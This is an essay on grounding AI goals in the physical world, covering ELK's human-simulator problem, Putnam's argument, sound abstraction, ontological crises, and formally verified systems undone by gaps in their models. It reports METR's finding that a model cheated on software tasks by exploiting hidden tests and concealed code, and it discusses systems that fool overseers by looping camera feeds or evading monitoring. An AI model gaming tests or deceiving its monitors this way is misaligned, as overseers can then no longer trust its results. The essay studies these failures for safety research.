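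The direct translator searches the predictor's points in space for the diamond and reports the result in the person's terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video, without using the points, and gives that as its answer. The direct translator therefore grounds its words in the physical state of the vault, to the extent that the predictor is right about the vault, while the human simulator grounds the same words in the judgement of someone who has only the video and the list of actions.

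People can supply reliable training answers only for situations they understand. In all of those situations, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers, so the two reporters have the same training loss. If people make a mistake in the training answers, the human simulator reproduces it and so has a lower loss than the direct translator.

Researchers have since looked for things to reward other than the answers themselves. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses this internal state only as a source of random numbers, to choose which situation to describe from those a person would consider compatible with the video. Its answers vary enough to earn the reward but still don't reveal where the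 diamond is.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this difficulty. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own beliefs, and an agent robustly capable if it acts optimally under every change in its environment. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent ends up simulating the evaluator. They also prove that if the evaluator is always right in training but would make mistakes elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

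One example is a model that labels computer code as correct or incorrect. An engineer checks the training examples and judges every one correctly. The model may have learned to recognise either correct code or code that the engineer would approve. These would lead to different labels only for code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

The theorem about perfect evaluators shows only that the bad outcome is possible, not how likely it is. It also doesn't apply to methods that favour honest agents over simulators, for example by inspecting an agent's internal workings. However, Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which avoids having to translate points in space into "inside a robber's pack". The Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report* calls mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's the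 core difficulty.

### Why data do not settle the choice

The vault table has the same ambiguity. Suppose the chance of a theft on a normal day is 5%. Doing nothing is then worth 9.5 under every grounding, while looping is worth 9 at best and guarding is worth 7, so the system does nothing whichever goal it has. On a day when a theft is certain but the system cannot loop the feed, it guards the vault under every grounding. A developer could watch thousands of days of either kind without learning which goal the system has.

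The developer could stage some thefts behind a looped feed and label them as failures. This would rule out a system that responds only to the picture, but not one that responds to whatever the developer can detect, because the developer knew about every staged theft.

Philosophers have a more general version of the problem. Putnam, in *Realism and Reason* (1977), and later works, used mathematical logic to attack the idea that a theory could determine what its own words refer to. The simplest version of his argument swaps objects around:

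1. Start with an interpretation in which "the_diamond" names the diamond and "in_vault" applies to the diamond and the pedestal. A brick lies in the yard outside.
2. Exchange the diamond and the brick throughout the interpretation. Now "the_diamond" names the brick, and "in_vault" applies to the brick and the pedestal.
3. The sentence "in_vault(the_diamond)" was true before and is true now. If the same exchange runs through every name, property and relation, every other sentence keeps its truth value too.

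The exchange works for any reshuffling of any collection of objects. PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* summarises a version in which "cat" applies to "cats*", which might be cherries. Putnam also constructed readings of "cat" and "mat" under which "A cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same possible situations as under the usual readings. So even an unlimited number of correctly labelled sentences would not settle what the individual words refer to. The philosopher Jody Azzouni says that a fixed set of true sentences can do little by itself to fix reference.

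Putnam raised the possibility that "cat" means cherries, which he did not believe, to argue against metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is as it is independently of how anyone thinks about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* presents the argument as a dilemma. Realists must accept either that a theory which passes every conceivable test could still be false or that the meanings of ordinary words are massively indeterminate, and Putnam found both options absurd.

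One reply is that reference depends on causes as well as on true sentences. People say "cat" because of their dealings with cats, not cherries. Putnam answered that this is just more theory, since the word "cause" can be reinterpreted like any other. His critics think this begs the question, because the causing itself, not a sentence about causing, ties a word to a thing. David Lewis also argues in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that Putnam's argument fails.

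The causal reply works well enough for engineers, whoever is right about realism. They can rule out the bizarre interpretations by checking that the symbol changes when they move the diamond but not when they move the brick.

The causal chain doesn't determine whether the symbol stands for the image, the diamond or the judge's verdict, because all three belong to it. Light from the diamond forms the image, which sets the symbol and convinces the judge. To find out which one the symbol tracks, engineers have to break the chain, for example by looping the camera feed and removing the diamond. If the symbol stays true, it was tracking the image.

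Defining a symbol by its causes also makes mistakes hard to explain. If a shop-window dummy sometimes sets "person_ahead" to true, then under a simple causal theory the symbol means "person or dummy", because both cause it, and it is never wrong about either. The robot's designers will want to count the dummy as an error, but they can do so only because they decided in advance that the symbol should mean "person".

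### Testing a grounding by agreement

Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, treats grounding as an empirical matter. He replaces the question "Are the symbols well grounded?" with "What are the symbols grounded as, and in what contexts?" An observer tests another agent's symbol by comparing it with one of its own. The agent's symbol is perfectly grounded, from the observer's point of view, if the observer gives each value the same probability for both symbols, whatever the observer has seen.

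Armstrong considers this far too strict in practice. Suppose two people each keep an estimate of how many people are in a room. The person inside is usually more reliable than the person outside, but a convincing humanoid robot in poor light could mislead even the person inside. Judging how well someone's symbol is grounded therefore involves finding out what that person can see and what would fool them.

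Relations between symbols also provide evidence about what they mean. Suppose "gavagai" means either a rabbit or a cooked meal, and "snark" probably means fur. If "snark" is nearly always true when "gavagai" is, then "gavagai" is more likely to mean a rabbit. Putnam's argument shows that the relation alone can't settle the meanings, because reinterpreting both words together can leave it unchanged. The evidence helps only if "snark" already has some connection to fur.

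Armstrong's test is more useful to the warehouse than a general theory of reference because a supervisor could carry it out. But the result, like the classifier's detection rate, depends on which situations are included. Suppose the owner of the vault opens it on 1,000 ordinary days and the symbol is right every time. The owner then stages ten thefts while the camera feed plays a loop, and the symbol is wrong every time. Overall agreement is 1,000 out of 1,010, or 99%, even though the symbol plainly follows the camera, so the owner should report the two conditions separately.

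How the observer checks a symbol also matters. If the owner checks it by looking at the same screen, a symbol that follows the camera will always match what the owner sees. Armstrong accepts that an observer can be entirely wrong about an agent's internal workings and still find its symbols well grounded. His example is an agent that feels fear and disgust together only when it is cold. An observer can treat the combination as a symbol for "cold" and predict the temperature from it, although the agent has no concept of cold. That is good enough for prediction under familiar conditions, but a safety proof also has to hold when conditions change.

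The symbol can also stop matching the diamond's actual state once a system starts to act on the symbol. Looped feeds may be rare enough in the records to ignore, but if a system gains 2 by looping the feed instead of guarding the diamond, looping is its best available plan. The system will therefore create the cases in which the symbol and the diamond's state differ.

### Two meanings of "success"

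In June 2026 this kind of ambiguity changed a measurement by a factor of more than twenty. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

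The model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup, although it thinks prompts and task wording can affect the rate.

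| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards those attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The highest is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the informative long tasks.

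Counting the cheating as success grounds "success" in the scoring program's output, which is similar to the camera image in the vault. The standard method is meant to measure whether the model did the work. But METR can mark only the cheating it detects, so in practice the method relies on the verdict of a judge with limited information. Undetected cheating would make the 11.3-hour figure too high. The figure could also underestimate what the model is capable of, because the model may have cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly.

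METR concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It was also somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so overt, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch more serious problems too. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to evade detection. A clean monitoring record would not show whether a model had stopped cheating or had become good at hiding it.

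## Defining everyday concepts in terms of physics

The most demanding way to ground a symbol in the physical state of the world is to define it inside a mathematical model of physics. "Hot" would mean that a quantity in the model exceeds a threshold, and "person_ahead" would mean that matter of a certain kind occupies the space in front of the robot. Looping a camera feed couldn't make such a symbol true, because its definition doesn't involve the camera. But someone would have to write the definition and show that the model describes the world.

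### Six levels of environment model

Dalrymple and colleagues sort environment models into six levels, according to how much safety each kind would give if people managed to build it.

| Level | Environment model | An example for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the code | A network trained on recordings of good driving |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A video model that predicts what the camera will show |
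| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models that humans have made | A generator that should find the textbook equations for braking plausible |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | The program about people in aisles, once experts have checked every line |
| 4 | Models that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | A braking model derived from the mechanics of tyres and floors |
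| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world | "If the scanner reads less than 1 m, the program outputs a brake command" |

Neither Level 0 nor Level 5 has a model, because the assumptions are unstated at Level 0 and absent at Level 5. Level 5 gives the strongest guarantee but covers few properties. It can't guarantee that "the robot never hits anyone," for example, because some possible worlds have frictionless floors. A claim about collisions can therefore reach Level 4 at best.

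Designers can mix levels within one system, for example by modeling the sensors rigorously and the people more loosely. Dalrymple and colleagues place engineers' hand-written models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. That seems generous, since equations of motion can be accurate without being derived from fundamental physics.

### Sound abstraction

A simplified model is a sound abstraction of a detailed one if it allows for everything the detailed model can do. Let F(x) be the set of detailed states that can follow state x, let a(x) be the abstract state that x belongs to, and let G(s) be the set of abstract states that the simplified model allows after s. The abstraction is sound if

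a(y) is in G(a(x)), for every state x and every y in F(x).

Taking one step in the detailed model and then simplifying must give a result that the simplified model allows from the simplified starting point. Dalrymple and colleagues write this as f∘a ≼ a∘g, with composition read from left to right. Their version also covers probabilistic models and lets a detailed state belong to several abstract ones.

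Suppose the temperature of a water tank changes by at most 3 degrees in one step, and an engineer describes it with three abstract states.

| Abstract state | Temperature now | Temperature one step later | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | Below 60 | Below 63 | Cool, warm |
| Warm | 60 to 90 | 57 to 93 | Cool, warm, hot |
| Hot | Above 90 | Above 87 | Warm, hot |

The abstract model correctly has no transition from cool to hot, because a tank below 60 degrees can't pass 90 in one step. The engineer can use this to prove that if the tank starts cool, a controller that opens a relief valve as soon as the tank is warm will always have opened it before the tank is hot.

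A sound model may also allow behavior that never happens. This one lets the tank go from cool to warm to hot in two steps, although the real tank would need at least eleven. Such errors cause false alarms but not false assurances. However, the engineer would need a model with more states to prove that operators have ten steps to react after the first warm reading.

If someone installs a heater that can raise the temperature by 40 degrees in one step, a tank at 55 degrees can reach 95. The tank can then jump from cool to hot, which makes the abstract model unsound. Every step of the proof about the valve is still valid, but the tank can now be hot while the valve is closed.

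Adding the missing jump would make the model sound again, but the engineer could no longer prove the theorem. A better repair is to split "cool" at 50 degrees. From 50 or below, the heater can bring the tank to 90 at most, which still counts as warm. If the controller opens the valve whenever the temperature is above 50, the engineer can prove the theorem again.

Soundness relates the abstract model only to the detailed model, so the limit of 3 degrees could still be wrong for the actual tank. A Level 4 model would have to derive that limit. Warming 1,000 kg of well-mixed water by 3 degrees takes about 12.6 megajoules. If a step lasts a minute, the limit holds as long as the tank gains or loses heat at no more than about 209 kilowatts. An engineer can compare that figure with the heaters' ratings, but can't derive from the laws of physics which heaters are installed.

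### Provably compliant systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose to build guarantees of this kind from the hardware up. They define a provably compliant system as hardware, software, a social system or any combination of these that provably meets a formal specification. Its main ingredients are:

- **Proof-carrying code:** software that comes with a proof, which a machine can check, that running it satisfies the specification.
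- **Provably compliant hardware:** for example, a lock that opens only for the correct key, or a graphics processor that refuses to run code without a proof.
- **Provable contracts:** secure hardware that checks a specification before it permits an action, such as a drone taking off.
- **Provable meta-contracts:** secure hardware that controls how people create and change the other contracts, for instance by enforcing a voting rule.

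Simple devices such as sensors, actuators and memory are at the bottom of the hierarchy. Each would have a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification and that a built-in protocol reveals any failure or tampering. Engineers would combine these devices into larger systems, and verifying a larger system would include verifying each component.

The definitions start at such a low level because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware, for example by causing faults in memory chips. Tegmark and Omohundro also mention an attack that hides an extra capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a backdoor. A model of the chip in ones and zeros has no variable for that charge, so it is unsound in the same way as the tank model that leaves out the heater.

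Most of this is still a research programme. Tegmark and Omohundro list the missing pieces as challenge problems. Engineers can approximate any physical system as a computation, but someone has to bound the approximation error and work out how it affects the system's behaviour. Nobody has a general formal method for deciding how far to trust a set of sensors that check one another. The proposal also calls for proofs that a device will detect every physically possible attack. Even if a device detects attacks reliably, an attacker can disable it by tampering if it erases its cryptographic keys whenever it senses tampering.

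Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling a superintelligent system. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. Because computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable adversary may find.

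The argument works if the axioms describe the computer and everything that can act on it. Otherwise, the violation may occur only in a world that is consistent with the axioms but physically impossible, such as one where people walk through walls. A proven property can also fail if the axioms omit a component, such as a capacitor.

### What physical law leaves out

Dalrymple and colleagues call Level 4 very ambitious and concede that it has limits, including immense computational cost. A tonne of water contains about 3 × 10²⁸ molecules, and no computer can track them all. They suggest layering approximate models, as science does when it describes fluids in terms of molecules, molecules in terms of atoms, and atoms in terms of elementary particles. This is realistic for the tank because physicists already know how to get from molecules to temperature, but no comparable chain of models connects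 atoms to a warehouse worker.

The second limit would remain even with unlimited computing power. Whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on what human cells are like. Physical laws describe how any arrangement of atoms will change, but not which arrangements exist, so someone has to infer the facts about cells from data and allow for uncertainty in them. A Level 4 guarantee about toxicity would therefore depend on biology as well as physics, just as the guarantee about the tank depends on an inventory of heaters. Similarly, if engineers proved that a DNA synthesizer never makes any sequence on a list of known pathogens, the proof wouldn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

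Nobody can derive people's behaviour from physics in practice either. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend describing it as a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and having the verifier check every one. The robot's theorem about moving obstacles already does this, since it covers any movement by a person at up to speed V. The designers don't have to model anyone's brain, but they must observe people to choose V.

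Physics is also unfinished. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that today's theories are, as far as anyone can tell, completely accurate in certain domains. Designers can require in the specification that the system never leave those domains. This is a good answer for predictions. Relativity, for example, did not measurably change any vehicle's braking distance. It is less satisfactory for definitions, because a concept defined in terms of the old theory's objects may have no meaning in a new theory without them.

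### Ontological crises

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not mention them at all. The agent then can't tell which states satisfy its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of kinds of things a model contains.

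De Blanc's solution is to translate the goal from the agent's old model to its new one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each state determines the probabilities of the agent's sensor readings. The utility function U is defined on the states of the old model, O₀. A map φ assigns each state of the new model, O₁, a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The new utility function, U∘φ, gives each new state the average utility of the old states, weighted by these probabilities.

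To find a good φ, he adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old states to the new ones. It need not be an exact inverse. Ideally, each model could then simulate the other. Someone could translate a new state into the old model, take an action there, translate the result back, and get the same prediction that the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc therefore looks for the pair of maps that minimises the total mismatch:

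Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Tˣ is the table of transition probabilities for action x, A is the table of sensor probabilities, and the subscripts indicate the model. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It is infinite if the approximation rules out something that the other model allows, the same error that makes an abstraction unsound. (The sensor terms follow de Blanc's verbal description, because the matrices in his printed formula have incompatible sizes.)

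In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points. The best result matched each end with the corresponding end, the new second location with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle location almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal gives the right end a utility of 1 and every other location 0, which is what most people would expect.

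This is an easy test, because the right end has its own sensor reading. If the goal had been to stand at the second location, the same map would give the new second location a utility of 1 and the new middle location 0.503. The designers might equally have wanted the middle to count for half, fully or not at all, and the original goal doesn't settle which. The translation also loses information. When the new middle location is translated into the old model and back, it returns to itself only 28% of the time.

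De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large ontologies. The search found several local optima, so it can return a translation that isn't the best one. The method also requires the agent's sensors and possible actions to stay the same. It doesn't cover continuous models, which excludes the change from classical to quantum physics that he used to introduce the problem.

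A controller with a fixed model never has such a crisis, but the warehouse robot could have one after a software update. Suppose the old software divided the floor into squares, and a safety rule mentioned "a square that contains a person". If the new software represents objects by their outlines, someone has to decide what the rule now means for a person whose arm extends into the next square.

### The diamond maximiser

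Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website explaining AI alignment, asks how to program an agent with unlimited computing power to make as much diamond as possible. It uses diamond because the goal seems easy to define. The agent only has to count each carbon atom covalently bonded to four others. In the vault example, the difficulty was making a goal refer to the diamond instead of the camera image. Here the goal is physical from the start, but the programmers may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, and they may not know how to find diamonds in the agent's model of it.

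Arbital illustrates the first difficulty with programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei. They let the agent consider only hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms, so that their definition of diamond applies to every hypothesis. The agent then observes quantum experiments. It would be sensible to redefine a carbon atom as an atom whose nucleus has six protons, but none of the agent's hypotheses contains nuclei. The simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence is a universe of classical atoms containing a giant computer, which simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in that imagined outer universe. Arbital says it isn't obvious what the agent would do.

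The programmers could let the agent consider any computer program as a hypothesis, but would then face the second difficulty. A program that predicts the camera's output well may contain a detailed model of the world in a format nobody can read. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* gives a small example. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a pattern that, in empty space, reappears after four steps, one cell further right and one further down. The "physics" is fully known and the definition of a glider is exact, but the scientists see only two cells, 25 apart on a diagonal. A program that correctly predicts those two cells need not contain anything that looks like a grid, so the scientists would still have to work out where in the program the gliders are.

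Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, uses the same definition of diamond to ask how to score an agent on what it achieves in the world. He warns against hard-coding today's physics, since the universe once looked Newtonian to scientists. An accurate model should contain something that roughly corresponds to atoms, but the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases. He considers de Blanc's paper a preliminary examination of an open problem.

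Soares also points out that a real agent is smaller than the world it has to model. An ideal predictor considers every environment a computer could simulate. If it is restricted to environments that need at most t steps of computation per turn, the predictor itself needs more than t steps per turn to consider them all. Any universe that contains the predictor therefore also needs more than t steps, so the predictor gives zero probability to its own existence.

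A real agent would therefore have to rely on coarser concepts. In Arbital's example, it would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. Arbital reports no known proposal for a formalism that assigns probabilities over such multi-level models. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) lists as a key question how to build these models so that people can locate their own concepts in them. Arbital predicts that an agent would find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics, so a crisis could come early.

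The Alignment Forum version of the article, *ontology identification*, suggests limiting the agent to models written in a language that people understand. A program could then search each new model for diamond, either by its structure (things bound to four similar things) or by its effects (whatever causes pictures of diamonds). The agent could ask its programmers about unclear cases. But "programmer" is also a concept from the old model, so the agent may no longer be able to identify them.

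Some cases would be unclear even to the programmers. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, and a definition of carbon from before the discovery of neutrons doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts. The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. If someone redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and cognitive abilities, the new definition will include or exclude chimpanzees, and choosing which is a moral decision as well as a scientific one.

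### Whether "harm" has a physical definition

Physical definitions have two advantages. Engineers can measure force, speed and temperature with instruments that the AI system doesn't control, and the laws that connect these quantities still hold in a new warehouse, whereas a classifier's error rate may change.

Designers can also often avoid defining "harm" or even "person". For example, they could treat every solid object taller than 10 centimetres as a possible person. That includes every worker, even one lying on the floor, so a theorem about such objects also covers the workers. Like a sound abstraction, the rule includes too much, so the robot will sometimes stop for an empty box. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly expect large safety gains from properties that are easy to specify, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials, though they agree that "Don't harm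 humans" lacks a formal specification.

The concept of harm is harder to avoid when the property in question is harm itself. Suppose a robot bruises a worker by shoving them out of the path of a falling pallet. Most people would say that the shove helped. A physical model could in principle predict what would have happened without the shove, but the definition would still need a rule for comparing the two outcomes, and physics doesn't provide one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm and of causation, but consider neither concept easy to formalise in general.

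Under Goodhart's law, a measurable substitute for harm may track it in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a system optimises for the substitute. For example, a robot could park across a fire exit without violating a specification that only limits the force of any contact.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that nobody can formalise values as a mathematically defined utility function, because values are too complex and mostly implicit. Organisms evolved many separate mechanisms for telling good from bad, which work at different levels and respond to different contexts. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will write a formula for harm in terms of atoms, but it doesn't show that no mathematical definition exists. A trained neural network is also a mathematical function, although nobody wrote it by hand and it may be wrong. A safety specification also has to do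 less than a utility function, since it must rule out some outcomes but doesn't have to rank them all.

Physical definitions therefore work best for brakes, locks and tanks, and for hazards that designers can surround with a generous safety margin. They are not enough when a system has to treat people differently from everything else. A robot that has to push boxes out of the aisle can't treat every box as a possible person. It has to tell people from boxes, and nobody has written a physical definition that does this.

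## How an incomplete environment model makes a proven-safe agent unsafe

A proof can mislead the people who rely on it even when its symbols have exact physical definitions, because the environment model may not match the environment. For example, b stands for the warehouse robot's braking power. Suppose a technician measured b as 2 m/s² on a dry floor, but the aisle is now wet and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s².

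The robot is travelling at 2 m/s, and a worker is standing still just over 1.31 m ahead. The distance rule barely permits acceleration at this distance, so the robot accelerates.

1. In 0.1 s it covers 0.205 m and reaches 2.1 m/s, which leaves a gap of about 1.10 m.
2. The rule now forbids further acceleration, so the robot brakes. On a dry floor it would stop just short of the worker.
3. On the wet floor it needs 2.1²/(2 × 1) ≈ 2.2 m to stop, twice what it has. About 0.6 s later it hits the worker at √(2.1² − 2 × 1 × 1.10) ≈ 1.5 m/s.

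The software obeyed the rule throughout, and no step of the proof was wrong. But the theorem covers only robots that can always brake at b or more, and this robot can't do that on the wet floor. The proof assumes that during braking, the gap shrinks no faster than the calculated stopping distance, v²/(2b). In the first tenth of a second of braking on this floor, the gap shrinks by about 0.21 m and the calculated stopping distance by only 0.10 m. A program that monitored the braking could detect this, but by then the robot would no longer have room to stop.

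A much smaller error would also have caused a collision. A robot that starts braking at exactly the distance the model requires hits the obstacle at v√(1 − b′/b), where v is its speed when it starts braking, b is the assumed deceleration, and b′ is the actual deceleration. If b′ is 1.8 m/s², 10% below the assumed value, the impact speed is still 0.66 m/s, almost a third of v.

Models can be wrong in other ways, and it helps to sort them by cause:

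- A wrong parameter: the model has the right variable with the wrong value, like b on the wet floor.
- A missing variable: nothing in the model represents how high the load is stacked, and a tall load topples onto someone when the robot brakes.
- A missing actor: a forklift runs into the back of the stopped robot and pushes it into a worker.
- An omitted part of the computer's own physics: interference flips one bit in memory, and a stored gap of 1 m becomes 5 m.
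- A mismatch between what the robot senses and what its designers named: the scanner gets no echo from a black coat, and the software records "path clear".

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for several of these gaps in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each runs on several servers that must keep their copies of the same data consistent.

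Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols that the servers use to coordinate, although the team searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. Two were in the specifications and three in the verification tools. The other eleven involved the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. A proof depends on assumptions about how this layer behaves.

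Some of the assumptions were about sizes. A Verdi server that had been offline needed a list of the requests it had missed. Once it had missed about 200, the list did not fit in the memory set aside for incoming messages, and the server crashed. At about 2,500, the list was too large for the sender to transmit as a single packet, and the sender stopped responding to clients. The proof did not cover memory use, so even after a fix for both problems, a server that had missed more than 500,000 requests could crash the sender. A function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory, the space a program uses to keep track of unfinished function calls.

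Chapar's model assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, which can lose packets or deliver them twice. In one test, a client stored "NA" and then replaced it with "Request". A second client read "Request" and stored "Reply". The network then delivered the packet containing "NA" again, and a server applied it as though it were new. A third client could now see the reply but not the request that had prompted it, an inconsistency that Chapar's proof was supposed to exclude.

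Another Verdi bug came from a mismatch between what the server detected and what the programmers took it to mean. After a crash, the server tried to open a snapshot file of its earlier state. If it couldn't open the file for any reason, such as having too many files open, the code treated the snapshot as nonexistent. The server then answered clients as if the operations recorded in the snapshot had never happened. Software that records "path clear" when a scanner gets no echo makes the same mistake.

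The specifications had similar problems. A test program for Chapar was meant to check that whenever a post announcing a photo was visible, the photo was visible too. The program had "post" where "photo" belonged, so it checked again for a post it had already found, and the check could never fail. Fonseca and colleagues also changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable the code that stops the server from executing a repeated request twice, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that their specification had never guaranteed this protection, and they added a comment to the code to make that clear.

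Three systems are too few to estimate general error rates. But the proofs seem to have worked where they applied, since mature unverified systems have many bugs in their protocols. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs.

### A key installed twice

The Wi-Fi case is a purer example of a missing variable. When a phone joins a protected network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers analysed this "4-way handshake" and proved it secure in 2005. Vanhoef, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, summarises an attack that he and Frank Piessens published in 2017, which works as follows:

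1. The phone receives the third message, sends the fourth message and then installs the key. From then on it encrypts each packet using the key and a counter, which must never repeat under the same key.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message. The access point has received no reply, so it sends the third message again.
3. The phone installs the same key a second time, which resets the counter.
4. The phone encrypts new packets with counter values that it has already used, and the attacker exploits the repetition to decrypt them.

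The proofs established that the key stays secret and that both parties are who they claim to be. Vanhoef points out that the attack doesn't contradict either result, because the attacker never obtains the negotiated key and never impersonates anyone in the handshake. The proofs didn't model when a device installs the key. An engineer reading the theorem would naturally take "secure" to mean that nobody else can read the traffic, which is a different property.

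Vanhoef reports that every Wi-Fi device was vulnerable to some variant of the attack. Android 6.0 and some Linux software fared worst, because another bug made them install an all-zero key. Windows and iOS violated the standard by ignoring repeats of the third message, which protected them from the 4-way handshake attack that worked on devices following the standard. A related attack still worked on Windows and iOS.

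Once the cause was known, researchers built a formal model of the protocol in which an attacker can exploit repeated counters. They could reproduce the attack in the model without countermeasures, and could prove that the key stays secret once suitable ones were added.

### An aircraft that changes course

ACAS X, a collision avoidance system from the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, the "intruder", gets too close. It is meant to keep aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. Its advice comes from a table so large that checking it directly would involve at least half a trillion cases. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, instead determined the geometric configurations in which an advisory is safe under a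 precise set of assumptions. One assumption, as *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) notes, concerns the pilot's reaction time. Another is that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.

A rough calculation shows why the second assumption matters. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, and one pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The pilot reacts after 5 seconds and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, as the models of ACAS X assume. If the intruder stays level, the aircraft is 100 feet above it about 11 seconds after the advice. If the intruder's pilot begins the same climb at the same moment, the two aircraft stay at the same height.

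In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) add the missing decision-maker, the intruder's pilot, by modelling the encounter as a game. ACAS X issues an advisory, the first pilot chooses a vertical acceleration, the intruder's pilot then chooses one independently, and both aircraft move. They prove that under certain conditions the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, even if the intruder's pilot makes the worst possible choices. They do not expect any pilot to aim for a collision, but a confused pilot may do the wrong thing.

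The new theorem assumes a limit on how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre. Without that limit, no such theorem could be true, because a pilot can't be sure of dodging a more agile aircraft. In the earlier work, every way of complying with a safe advisory avoided a collision, whereas the new theorem shows only that a safe manoeuvre exists, and the pilot still has to choose it.

All these proofs concern safe regions, not the table. An exhaustive comparison of the table with the earlier regions confirmed that parts of the table were safe but also found counterexamples.

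### The computer is part of the environment too

A proof about a program usually assumes that the computer executes instructions perfectly. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the "rowhammer" attack to show how this assumption can fail. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a proof, based on a computer's circuit diagram and the theoretical behaviour of transistors, that a program cannot change a certain memory cell. In a rowhammer attack, the program rapidly changes the cells on either side. This disturbs the protected cell electromagnetically and changes its contents, although the program never writes to it. The proof would be correct for ideal transistors, but real transistors are not ideal.

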